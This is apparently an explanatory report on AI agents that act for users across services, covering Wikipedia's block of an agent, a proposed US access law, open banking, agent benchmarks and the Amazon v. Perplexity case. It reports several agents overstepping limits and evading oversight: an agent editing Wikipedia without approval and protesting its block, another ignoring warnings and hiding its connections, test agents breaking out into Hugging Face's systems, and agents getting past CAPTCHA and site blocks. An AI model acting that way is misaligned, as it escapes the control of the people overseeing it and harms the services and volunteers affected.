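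According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), a Wikipedia editor indefinitely blocked an AI agent's account because it ran bot scripts without approval. Wikipedia allows bots, but their operators must first disclose them and get the community's approval. The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm, said he wanted to add important material that Wikipedia lacked, and he called the ban an overreaction. A post on the agent's blog described the block as "Fair" because nobody had applied for approval. According to the blog, Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and published its changes without asking him.

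Volunteers still had to deal with the agent after the block. Shortly before it, one editor had silenced the agent by posting a string of characters designed to make Claude-based agents stop. When the agent began posting on its talk page again several days later, an editor tried the string again, but it failed, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent posted a conduct complaint against that editor on the talk page, the only page it could still edit, and editors then blocked it from that page too. Jacobs later admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the affair, so outsiders can't tell how much of its protest was his idea.

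On 20 March, after the block, editors adopted a stricter rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with exceptions for translation and for copyediting one's own text. Editors were "being overwhelmed" by reports about language models, according to an explanation quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, was also thinking of agents, and said in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

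This case is difficult for the delegation argument. Almost anyone may edit Wikipedia, so Jacobs had the entitlement that he passed to his agent. The agent identified itself, but only after volunteers had caught it. A rate limit might not have helped either, since the agent kept to a human pace, according to The Wikipedian, although the agent's blog mentions editing "at scale". But an agent can write an article far faster than a volunteer can check its sources, and the person who sends the agent doesn't have to do that checking. The volunteers who do it also made the rule, in a public debate, whereas Amazon's customers have no such say in its terms.

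Whether Wikipedia should refuse AI edits permanently depends on what it is for. Jimmy Wales, its cofounder, says in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that models still invent facts too often to edit directly. If agents became more reliable than human editors, that objection would disappear, but not the wish for a "purely human-written corpus", a phrase from the headline of IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). A chess tournament for people can likewise exclude computers however well they play. A critic may answer that encyclopedia readers want accurate articles and don't care who wrote them, but that argument is weaker for a support group, where members want to hear from people who have been through the same thing.

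A ban on agents is also hard to enforce fairly, because agents that announce themselves are the easiest to remove. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, which ignored warnings and routed its edits through home internet connections.

Wikipedia refuses to let agents write, but an agent can still read an article for Ana. Wales would welcome agents that alert editors to niche news they might otherwise miss. Most commercial services can't use the volunteers' argument, because nobody else on an airline's website needs Ana to change her flight herself.

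## The case for access on condition that agents are registered and bound by duties

An airline that had to admit every program claiming to act for a customer would have few defences against thieves, but if it could refuse any agent for any reason, Ana could not rely on hers. Some lawmakers therefore want services to admit agents, but only those that identify themselves and are bound by legal duties to their users.

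Linking access to registration and duties makes both the access and the conditions easier to accept. If an identifying label gave agents a right of access, honest providers would want one for their agents, and services could treat unlabelled programs with more suspicion.

### Credentials and infrastructure

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify agents. Users would give their agents credentials that show whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed, built on sign-in standards that websites already use. Without this information, a website has little choice except to admit all agents or try to block them all. An airline could use the credentials to let a customer's agent change her flight while turning away a program that nobody had authorised. If something went wrong, the records would link the agent's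 actions to a person.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that society also needs shared systems outside the agents. They compare these to HTTPS, the protocol that protects a browser's connection to a website. The systems would tie actions to agents and their users, shape how agents deal with others, and help people detect and undo harm. Their proposals include certificates of an agent's properties and separate channels for agent traffic, which a service could close in an emergency without cutting off human users.

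These tools don't oblige a service to admit anyone. An airline could adopt all of them and just get better at recognising and refusing agents. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has tried to add such an obligation to US federal law.

### Warner's bill and its status

On 29 June 2026, Warner released a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), short for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer. A similar earlier bill of his, summarised in BillTrack50's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025), would have opened messaging and social media platforms with over 100 million monthly users. The new draft lowers the threshold to 50 million and adds shops, personal finance and AI services.

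He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate record lists it with the same title and page count (25) as the draft, and an analysis of the introduced bill by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main provisions. Neither source indicates a change of substance, though they would not show small changes in wording. The details below come from the draft.

Warner introduced the bill without cosponsors, and it was still in the Senate's commerce committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027, and a bill with a single sponsor from the minority party has poor odds. It matters mainly because it turns the conditional view into detailed rules. The law professor Ellen Goodman calls it the first federal bill aimed directly at the power of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's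 *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*.

### Who is covered

The draft applies to a "large online platform", which it defines as a product, application or service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The platform must also belong to a business that offers communications, retail or information services to consumers. Social media, online shops, personal finance and AI services all count, so a chatbot with enough users would also have to admit rival agents. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the 50 million must use one product or may be spread across a company's products.

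A "custodial user agent" is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with such a platform on her behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable, so not every user-authorised agent qualifies. Comet, for example, would have trouble meeting the transparency requirement because it sends an ordinary browser label.

Every user of a large platform would have the right to appoint one or more of these agents to manage her interactions, purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent would get no more access than she has.

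### What the platform must offer

The platform must maintain an interface through which agents can do these things, on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms", a phrase also used in patent licensing. It must document the interface for competing agent providers but need not show them its source code. It must give reasonable notice of changes. The platform breaks the law if it makes a change that has the purpose or substantial effect of unreasonably undermining agents' access.

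A platform may set reasonable thresholds for the number and kind of requests and charge agents that exceed them. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. Fees and limits must be public and proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and an agent provider can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to review them. These rules address the objection about server load well, but they help much less if a service fears losing advertising revenue, because that loss is hard to describe as a cost of providing access.

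A platform cannot reserve access for its own agent. If Amazon connects its shopping assistant to its store in the way the draft describes, it must offer competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. If Amazon's assistant could add an item to an existing delivery, which Comet could not do, Amazon would have to let registered rivals do the same. Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes about what counts as equivalent, and they seem likely wherever a platform's assistant uses data that users never see.

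Platforms can still refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, one whose user has withdrawn consent, or one that fails the platform's privacy and security standards. Each platform writes its own standards, but they can go only as far as a threat to its service or its users' data reasonably requires. It must file them with the FTC, which publishes them. The platform must also report each refusal to the FTC, explain it to the agent provider, and allow 14 days to fix the problem, a number the draft puts in square brackets to mark it as provisional.

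The agent provider can appeal, and the FTC can order access if the refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted" by the platform. Pattison and colleagues would go further and require the platform to show that no milder measure could work. Under Warner's draft, a platform with a plausible security reason could keep an agent out even if a rate limit or a purchase confirmation might have been enough. The draft would still let an outside body see the platform's evidence, which neither users nor agent providers can inspect now.

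### Registration and the agent's duties

An agent provider must register with the FTC before its agents use the interface. The FTC may let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and then the FTC or a recognised certification body must evaluate the registration within 180 days. The text doesn't clearly prevent an agent from operating before that evaluation, based only on its provider's attestation.

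Warner's office justifies registration by citing "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app linked to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The office wants to stop malicious apps from posing as software that helps users. Self-attestation would be a weak barrier to such apps because their developers could attest falsely, but it would give the FTC a named party to pursue afterwards.

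The duties resemble those of a human fiduciary, someone the law requires to put another person's interests first. An agent must:

- protect the data that the user gives it or that it reaches on her behalf;
- never benefit itself at her expense, cause her foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations;
- use her data only for the delegated task, and never for advertising, profiling or sale;
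- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep a real-time record of its actions and show it to her on request;
- pass her authority to another agent only with her specific consent, and only if that agent owes her the same duties.

No contract or consent form can waive these duties. They address the worry that a provider might profit from access it gained in the user's name. Pattison and colleagues' delegation argument relied on the provider's good behaviour to prevent this. Since software can't owe duties in practice, the draft also requires providers to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply. A pattern of violations by an agent counts against its provider.

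The FTC can remove a provider from the register for violating the duties. It can also enforce the act as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices, counting each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. A provider that secretly sold a million users' mail would face a million violations. Users can complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

### Ana's trip under the draft

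Suppose Ana lives in the United States and her agent has to rearrange the same trip.

| Service | Would the draft cover it? |
|---|---|
| Mail | Yes, if it is one of the few with more than 50 million US subscribers |
| Calendar | Only if it is that large, or if its company's other products count towards the total |
| Airline | Doubtful. No US airline carries 50 million people in a month, though the largest loyalty programmes have more members than that |
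| Payment | Probably for the largest banks and payment apps, not for most others |
| Hotel | Not a single hotel. For a big chain it depends, again, on whether loyalty members are customers |

The draft would therefore help Ana's agent find the cancellation notice but might not help it change the flight. If the airline is below the threshold, it could still refuse agents, as it can now. The threshold spares small businesses the cost of building an interface, but an airline can have far fewer than 50 million customers and still be the only one that flies her route.

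Ana's mail company would have to let the agent search her inbox as she can, charge it nothing below a reasonable threshold, and cut it off when she withdraws permission. Her agent provider would have to register, protect what the agent read, and keep the record. The provider's duties seem to reach further than the right of access, because they attach to the agent and to any authority its user grants, and the draft doesn't limit them to large platforms. Once Ana's agent qualifies as a custodial user agent because it reads her mail, it arguably has to act loyally even when it chooses a seat at an airline that has no duty to give it access.

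Ana's agent asks the hotel's agent to move her stay. If that request hands over some of Ana's authority, she must specifically approve it and the hotel's agent must owe her the same loyalty as her own agent does. It can hardly do so while charging her for the extra night on the hotel's behalf. It makes more sense to treat the message as a request to the other side of a deal, like a phone call to the front desk. The draft doesn't say how to distinguish such requests from transfers of authority, and a rule for this would be needed where agents hand each other tasks all day.

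If the agent buys that non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, it has gone against Ana's directions and perhaps failed to take ordinary care. She can demand the record and complain to the FTC, but she doesn't get her money back because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the draft bill doesn't divide losses between users, sellers, platforms and agent providers. It also doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract. It sets up a group of agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, but only harm to "businesses and the Government", not to users like Ana.

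### Auditing and independence

In Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman sets out prerequisites for a system like this, including that agents' dealings with platforms and consumers protect privacy and security. She writes that these prerequisites are not yet in place, which is probably why Warner started with a discussion draft. The draft's deadlines partly support her view. The US standards institute NIST would have 180 days after enactment to identify or write the technical standards for agents, including those for proving delegation. Platforms would have to publish the documentation for their interfaces within 120 days.

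Even with standards in place, it would be difficult to check whether an agent had been loyal. The record Ana can demand lists what the agent did, but it doesn't have to include the flights the agent found and rejected. If the agent took a commission from one airline and chose a fare that was $40 more expensive, the record might show only an ordinary purchase. Warner's office says affiliate links could be an acceptable way to fund an agent, provided the agent doesn't put its own interests above the user's. To check that, an auditor would need the original search results and a way to tell a biased choice from a poor one.

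Certification bodies could do this work, but certification is voluntary for providers. A certified provider is presumed to comply unless others show otherwise. The draft bars a body from certifying providers if a single agent provider or platform owns it or supplies most of its revenue. It allows a body to earn all its income from the industry as a whole, an arrangement for which credit-rating agencies drew heavy criticism after the 2008 financial crisis.

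Agents also need independence from the platforms, and the draft relies on duties of conduct to secure it. A company that sells advertising to shops could run a registered agent that buys from those shops. The company would be barred from using Ana's data for advertising and from benefiting at her expense, but it would not have to separate the agent from its advertising business. A separation rule would be easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty in each purchase, but it would exclude some of the companies most able to build good agents.

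### Registration and small providers

The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* predicts that start-ups "will be able to compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". The right of access does favour start-ups, because without it they have to negotiate with each platform, and a large AI company has more to offer in return.

Registration, however, tends to favor large providers over small ones. Each platform may write its own security standards, so a small provider could have to meet dozens of them, each with a 14-day period to fix faults. Providers can appeal a refusal to the FTC, but a two-person company without a legal department may give up on that platform instead. Certification would also cost money, and providers that skip it would lose the presumption of compliance.

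The draft goes furthest in counting people who run agents only for themselves as providers. If Ana installed a free agent on her laptop and used it at a large shop through the interface, she would first have to register with the FTC, even though her duties would protect only her. That gives her a reason to rent an agent from a company that has already registered. An exemption for personal use would solve this for honest users, but thieves could claim it too, so platforms would still want some proof of who was behind the agent. The draft would instead allow the FTC to make self-attestation quick and free for individuals.

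### Gaps in the bargain

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill assumes agents will connect through a separate channel and doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as that user. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involves agents of this second kind. Some providers will keep using the browser if it remains easier than registering.

The right to delegate could make it harder for communities meant for people to keep agents out. It covers a user's posts as well as her purchases, and the draft has no exception for a forum whose members want to hear only from each other. A forum might still ban AI-written posts for everyone, since an agent has no greater rights than its user. Banning all agents would be harder to defend on a large platform, where the permitted reasons for refusal concern registration, consent, fraud, privacy and security.

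Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, when he presented the bill. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The registry would not have stopped them, because no user had sent them and no provider would have registered them for the task. The incident is more relevant to Davis Wright Tremaine's concern that the bill's compulsory interfaces may give attackers more ways in.

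### Open banking

British banks have had to give outside firms access on similar conditions since January 2018. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK competition regulator, had ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface. PSD2, an EU directive that then applied in Britain, required banks generally to let outside firms read a customer's payment accounts or start payments if the customer agreed. The firms had to be authorised by or registered with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and hold insurance or a comparable guarantee. Banks could not require them to sign a contract first.

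Use of open banking grew slowly at first. Open Banking Limited, the body that maintains the British standard, reported a million users in January 2020 and ten million in 2024. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) found that new financial firms entered the market after countries adopted open banking policies. In Britain, they linked open banking to better access to financial advice and credit for consumers, and to new lenders for small businesses. But their model showed that when lenders use the data, prices can rise for riskier borrowers and for people who prefer to keep their accounts private.

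The details of the rules affected how useful the right was. For the first few years, customers had to prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days to keep an outside app connected. Many let the connection drop, and the FCA relaxed the rule in 2022. Licensing also encouraged apps to use intermediaries. Many apps connect through a specialist firm that already has a licence and links to each bank. Visa bought one of the largest, Tink, in 2022. If agent registration worked the same way, Ana might have plenty of agents to choose from, but a few companies might control the connections those agents rely on.

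Open banking was easier to regulate than agents would be under Warner's draft. Regulators had to define only two activities, reading an account and starting a payment, whereas a custodial user agent may do nearly anything its user can do on a platform. Regulators also decided in advance who pays when a payment made through an outside firm wasn't authorised by the customer. Her bank normally refunds her first, then recovers the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. Ana would have that protection if a thief used a payment app to empty her account, but it might not help her with the ticket for the wrong day, since she did authorise the agent to buy one.

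## What agents do across services today

The dispute over access rests on the assumptions that people want agents to do what Ana's does and that agents can do it. There is little public evidence on either point. Nobody seems to have counted how often an agent has read something at one company, booked at a second and paid at a third in a single task. The available figures cover the tools that developers publish, what Perplexity's users ask its agents to do, and how often agents finish test tasks.

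### Tools that developers publish

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 MCP tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. To find them, Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, a kind of public bookmark, and added servers from the Smithery registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers with clearly described tools.

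The same model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do and by field of work. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or someone's inbox. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools, and agreed with the model 81% of the time on what a tool does and 78% of the time on its field. They agreed with each other much less about fields than about what tools do, so the figures on reading and acting are more reliable than those on fields.

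Software development and other IT work made up 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of the tools but 5% of the downloads. Agents therefore more typically use MCP for tasks like moving code between a repository and a test server than for changing a hotel booking.

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most published tools still only read or analyse, so the rise reflects which servers developers choose more than what they build. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove much of the rise, and general-purpose tools of this sort grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Microsoft's Playwright server, for example, lets an agent operate web pages through MCP. This blurs the line between two of the routes to a service, because the developer has adopted MCP while the websites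 the agent visits may not support any such protocol.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading and nine for acting, an installation counts mostly as action even if the agent only reads. The figures also leave out private servers, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors that people switch on in a chat assistant. Ana would probably use one of those connectors for her mail, so the data don't cover people like her. In Smithery's own counts, which include some remote servers, the share of IT tools is 80% instead of 90%. Stein warns that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out.

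Even perfect counts of this kind couldn't show whether agents cross between services, because a server usually connects to one service, and a mail server and a payment server may have entirely different users. Financial regulators are interested in the growth of servers that can make payments, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but these counts don't show whether an agent had read anyone's email before it paid. Counts of browser tools show even less, because they don't include which sites the agents visit.

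### What Perplexity's users ask for

Usage records are more direct evidence of what agents do, but the most detailed public ones cover a single company and were co-written by its employees. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Perplexity's Comet browser from July to October 2025. They classified every request that 100,000 users of its agent made in which the agent controlled the browser or acted in an outside application.

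Fewer of these users seem to be programmers than among people who download MCP servers, although digital technology workers were still the largest occupational group. Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing email, made up 36% of requests, and Ana's mail and calendar tasks would belong in this group. Learning and research made up 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. More than half of the requests were for personal purposes. Google's document editors accounted for 12% of requests, email services for 11% and LinkedIn for 9%.

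The version of Perplexity's agent that Yang and colleagues studied worked in a single web environment, so it couldn't have carried a date from a traveller's inbox to an airline's booking page in one go. They also excluded requests that triggered more than one browser, MCP or API call, which they describe as rare. Such requests may have been rare mainly because users had little reason to ask for something the agent couldn't do. On 23 October 2025, the day after the data end, Perplexity began to release a version that handles several browser tabs.

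*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) examines Perplexity Computer, an agent that plans a job, gives parts of it to subordinate agents and can call outside services through connectors. The researchers compared 10,000 pairs of sessions from February to May 2026. In each pair, the same user typed almost exactly the same request into Computer and into Perplexity's ordinary search. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search.

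Only 7.9% of the Computer sessions called a connector, compared with 23% in finance. Sessions that called one made 15 calls on average. The study doesn't distinguish between types of use, so an agent that made 15 calls could have gathered figures from five companies or searched one mailbox fifteen times.

The 7.9% is also hard to generalise. The researchers kept only sessions in which Computer did more than find and summarise information, which raises the figure. But they also required that the user had put the same request to a search engine, which lowers it, perhaps by a lot, because few people use a search engine for tasks such as moving a hotel booking. Visits through the browser don't count as connector calls either.

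Computer paused to ask for approval in 24% of sessions, and users stopped it in 3.7%. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* interprets the low number of stops as a sign of trust, although a user who steps away during a 26-minute run won't stop it either. Neither Perplexity study reports how many services a user had linked or how many a single task reached, and no public figures for either seem to exist.

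### How often agents finish the job

Marro and Torr cite a rise in WebArena scores to 71.6% in January 2026. That rise is now mainly of historical interest, because it settled whether agents can learn to operate a website. A trip like Ana's also requires the agent to pass the right facts from one service to the next and take each step in the right order.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested 24 models on 750 tasks that drew on 121 MCP servers. To create each task, they had an agent pursue a goal on the live servers and recorded what a successful run achieved, such as reading a certain value or changing a certain record. Because an agent that succeeds only some of the time isn't much use, a model had to produce the same effects in all three attempts to pass. It could use any equivalent tool to do so.

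The best model solved 51% of the tasks and GLM-5.1 came second with 50.3%, but 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average success rate across all 24 models fell from 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools to 23% for three or four and 13% for five or more. Ana's agent has to find an email, check a calendar, search for flights, book one, pay and write to the hotel, so her trip would probably fall in the longest group. On tasks that required agents to choose between servers or combine them, the average was about 14%. Many of the 24 models were small, so the best ones presumably did better than this average.

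Agents rarely confused one service with another, calling the right tool on the wrong server in 0.2% of runs. Long chains of dependent steps caused far more failures, and those chains can also occur in tasks within a single company's product.

The strongest models also mostly passed or failed the same tasks each time. Their success rate on a single attempt was only seven or eight points higher than their rate for three in a row, roughly 58% against 51%. If every task had carried the same 58% chance of success, they would have succeeded three times in a row only about 20% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58). A provider could therefore find out which jobs its agent can't do and have it decline them.

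Some features of the test make agents look worse than they are. Kamiński and colleagues scored agents on recorded server responses to give every model the same conditions, so an agent that took a sensible route nobody had recorded received an error. When people reviewed one model's results, they agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of the grades overall, which suggests that the grader marked some good runs as failures.

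Other features of the test make the agents look more capable than they would be in practice. Each model was given the tools it needed, mixed with some irrelevant ones. When the researchers placed those tools in a catalogue of 1,168 instead, accuracy dropped by 16 to 23 points. Also, 88% of the tasks only required reading data, whereas Ana needs her agent to spend money.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) tests agents on simulated versions of personal applications, including the workplace suite Lark and the social network Rednote. Some tasks span several applications. No agent got above 50% accuracy. Email was the easiest application for most models because its tasks are simple and short. Social media and collaboration tools were harder, and agents did worst when they had to navigate and edit long documents. So Ana's agent would probably find the cancellation notice but run into difficulty later.

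Both tests date from mid-2026, and newer models may already do better. But neither test includes a service that tries to block the agent.

How an agent reaches a service also affects its results. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software company with separate services for project management, code, chat and files. Agents given the right MCP tools scored almost 14 points higher than agents with a text-only browser and cost 54% less per task. When agents had to search for tools among more than 18,000, the advantage shrank to about 5 points. The models are a year old and a text-only browser is a weak baseline, so the gap could be smaller today. If some of the gap remains, a service that refuses to offer tools makes agents more expensive and less reliable on its pages, even if it doesn't block them.

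### How far services let agents in

Some companies clearly want agents to use their services. PayPal, Stripe and GitHub publish official MCP servers, which Stein defines as those from registered companies that are marked as official on two widely used lists. Official servers offer only about 5% of the tools but received 45 million of 78 million downloads. That share doesn't measure how much of agents' activity services have agreed to, because Microsoft's Playwright also counts as official, and Microsoft doesn't own most of the websites that agents operate with it.

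In Cloudflare's figures for 2025, programs that collect training data produced far more traffic than user-directed agents, which suggests that agents like Ana's were still a small part of automated traffic. The figure for user-directed agents is a minimum, though, because Cloudflare can count only the agents it recognises. If an agent works in Ana's own browser, with an ordinary browser label, its traffic looks like hers.

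How much agent activity stays hidden depends on whether agents identify themselves, and many have no strong reason to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, uses Perplexity's Comet as its example of a browser agent. Perplexity publishes one label for its crawler and another for the program that fetches a page when a user asks a question, but Cloudflare documented other Perplexity crawlers that used generic labels and got past blocks. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant" and therefore needn't obey robots.txt.

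*The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that a website may have no relationship with the company behind an agent and no way to negotiate terms with it, since robots.txt was made for crawlers. Comet received the survey's highest autonomy rating because it continues without the user once started, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps. The survey found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing. An airline that encounters an unlabelled agent therefore can't look up how carefully it behaves.

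Asking an agent to identify itself can work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which browser agents filled in an online survey, to see how they behaved and whether they could be detected. Claude's agent correctly identified itself 33 times, named ChatGPT once and denied once that it was using a language model. Perplexity's agent was detectable because it pasted its answers into the form. An airline could ask the same question on its booking page, but a thief can tell an agent to lie. Pasted text is also weak evidence, since people paste too.

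Nobody seems to have measured what share of services block agents, but any website can use Turnstile, a free Cloudflare check meant to stop programs while letting people through. Pattison and colleagues list ways around such checks: an agent can take over a browser in which the user has already signed in, use cookies that the user supplies, work through a browser extension or call a program that solves CAPTCHAs. They write that circumvention soon follows each new defence. Amazon has similarly complained that Perplexity got past its security measure within a day.

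### Is interoperability "effectively unavoidable"?

Marro and Torr claim that agents make interoperability both much cheaper and "effectively unavoidable". The evidence tends to support the claim about cost. Stein found that the number of public MCP tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of new servers that showed signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% to 62%. Language models now help write many of the connections that engineers used to write alone. But Stein didn't measure what a connection costs, and an AI-written server that nobody maintains may not save much.

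There is some evidence that restrictive terms and initial technical blocks don't stop agents from visiting a service. LinkedIn's terms restrict automated access, yet it was the third most common destination for Comet's agent. Amazon was fifth, with 3.5% of requests, over a period that included its attempt to block Comet in August 2025. The data cover requests rather than completed tasks, and they end before Amazon sued.

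Interoperability in Marro and Torr's sense would require any two services to exchange data and coordinate work through an agent, which is much more than having an agent visit each one. Agents fail about half of the tasks on test servers that do nothing to stop them, and a service that wants to stop them only has to make them too unreliable to use.

A single service can greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a task. Suppose a traveler's trip has six steps and her agent succeeds at each 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the trip about 74% of the time. If the airline alone makes its step harder, cutting the agent's success rate there to 70%, the agent completes the trip only about 54% of the time. Agents may improve faster than services add such obstacles, but tests on cooperative servers can't show whether they will.

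The data therefore support a narrower claim than Marro and Torr's. Connecting to a service probably takes less work than it used to, and a service that people can reach through a browser can't rely on its terms of use to keep agents away. It is still only a prediction that users can count on an agent to connect any two services, even when one of them resists.

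## Whose permission counts in law

If a service's terms of use fail to keep an agent out, the service can sue. The court must then decide whether access is unlawful when the account holder has allowed it but the service has forbidden it. In the United States, most of the argument has concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 criminal law against hacking that also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, an alert from a US law firm, lists what a victim must prove. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer (in practice, almost any computer on the internet) without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

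The act doesn't say whose authorisation counts when one party holds the account and another owns the server.

### Power Ventures, Van Buren and hiQ

*Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, comes closest to an answer. Power ran a website where people could manage several social network accounts, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. After Power used this access to send promotional messages, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's network address, but Power switched to other addresses. According to a summary in Mondaq, the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their login details with it. The judges compared this to a bank that may turn away a man carrying a shotgun, even if a friend has lent him the key to a safe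 deposit box there. They also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His job entitled him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because it covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to a person, not misusing parts that are open to them. The Court left open whether a written policy can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

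*hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the act probably requires no authorisation to access a page anyone can open without a password. But the trial court then found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement for scraping and using fake profiles, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's alert. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

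Ana's booking sits behind a password, so *hiQ* does little for her agent, and *Power Ventures* seemed to give the airline the last word.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, four days after sending its cease-and-desist letter. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet shops for a real person. In the complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon relied on the CFAA and California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

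On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the whole case. She found that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever Amazon's customers had permitted, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on *Power Ventures*. She ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon's systems with AI agents and to destroy the data the agents had obtained there. The appeals court paused the order before it could take effect on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

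At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report on Stockopedia. He said much of the case depended on the proper analogy.

The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. Its reasoning starts from the exchange of screenshots and instructions between Comet's assistant and Perplexity's servers. The law firm WSGR explains that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, because only the browser on the user's computer does. Following *Van Buren*, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, which Perplexity's own machines had not done. They found that Perplexity had not entered through the assistant either, because the act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*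 (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this reasoning, the user is the person who enters Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The judges distinguished the earlier cases partly on the same ground. Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension had only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), a legal news report, notes that the court placed Comet's assistant between the two because it does more than passively collect data.

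EFF calls the result a "commonsense technical interpretation". The account of which computer contacts which is convincing, but it doesn't fully settle who is acting. A tool can't be the party that enters a computer, but two parties can operate one tool, and Perplexity's servers choose the clicks. The court resolved this question with the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were an intruder, customers who used Comet might be criminals for helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted that. This is a good reason to read the act narrowly, but it would apply to almost any agent that customers send, including ones unlike Comet.

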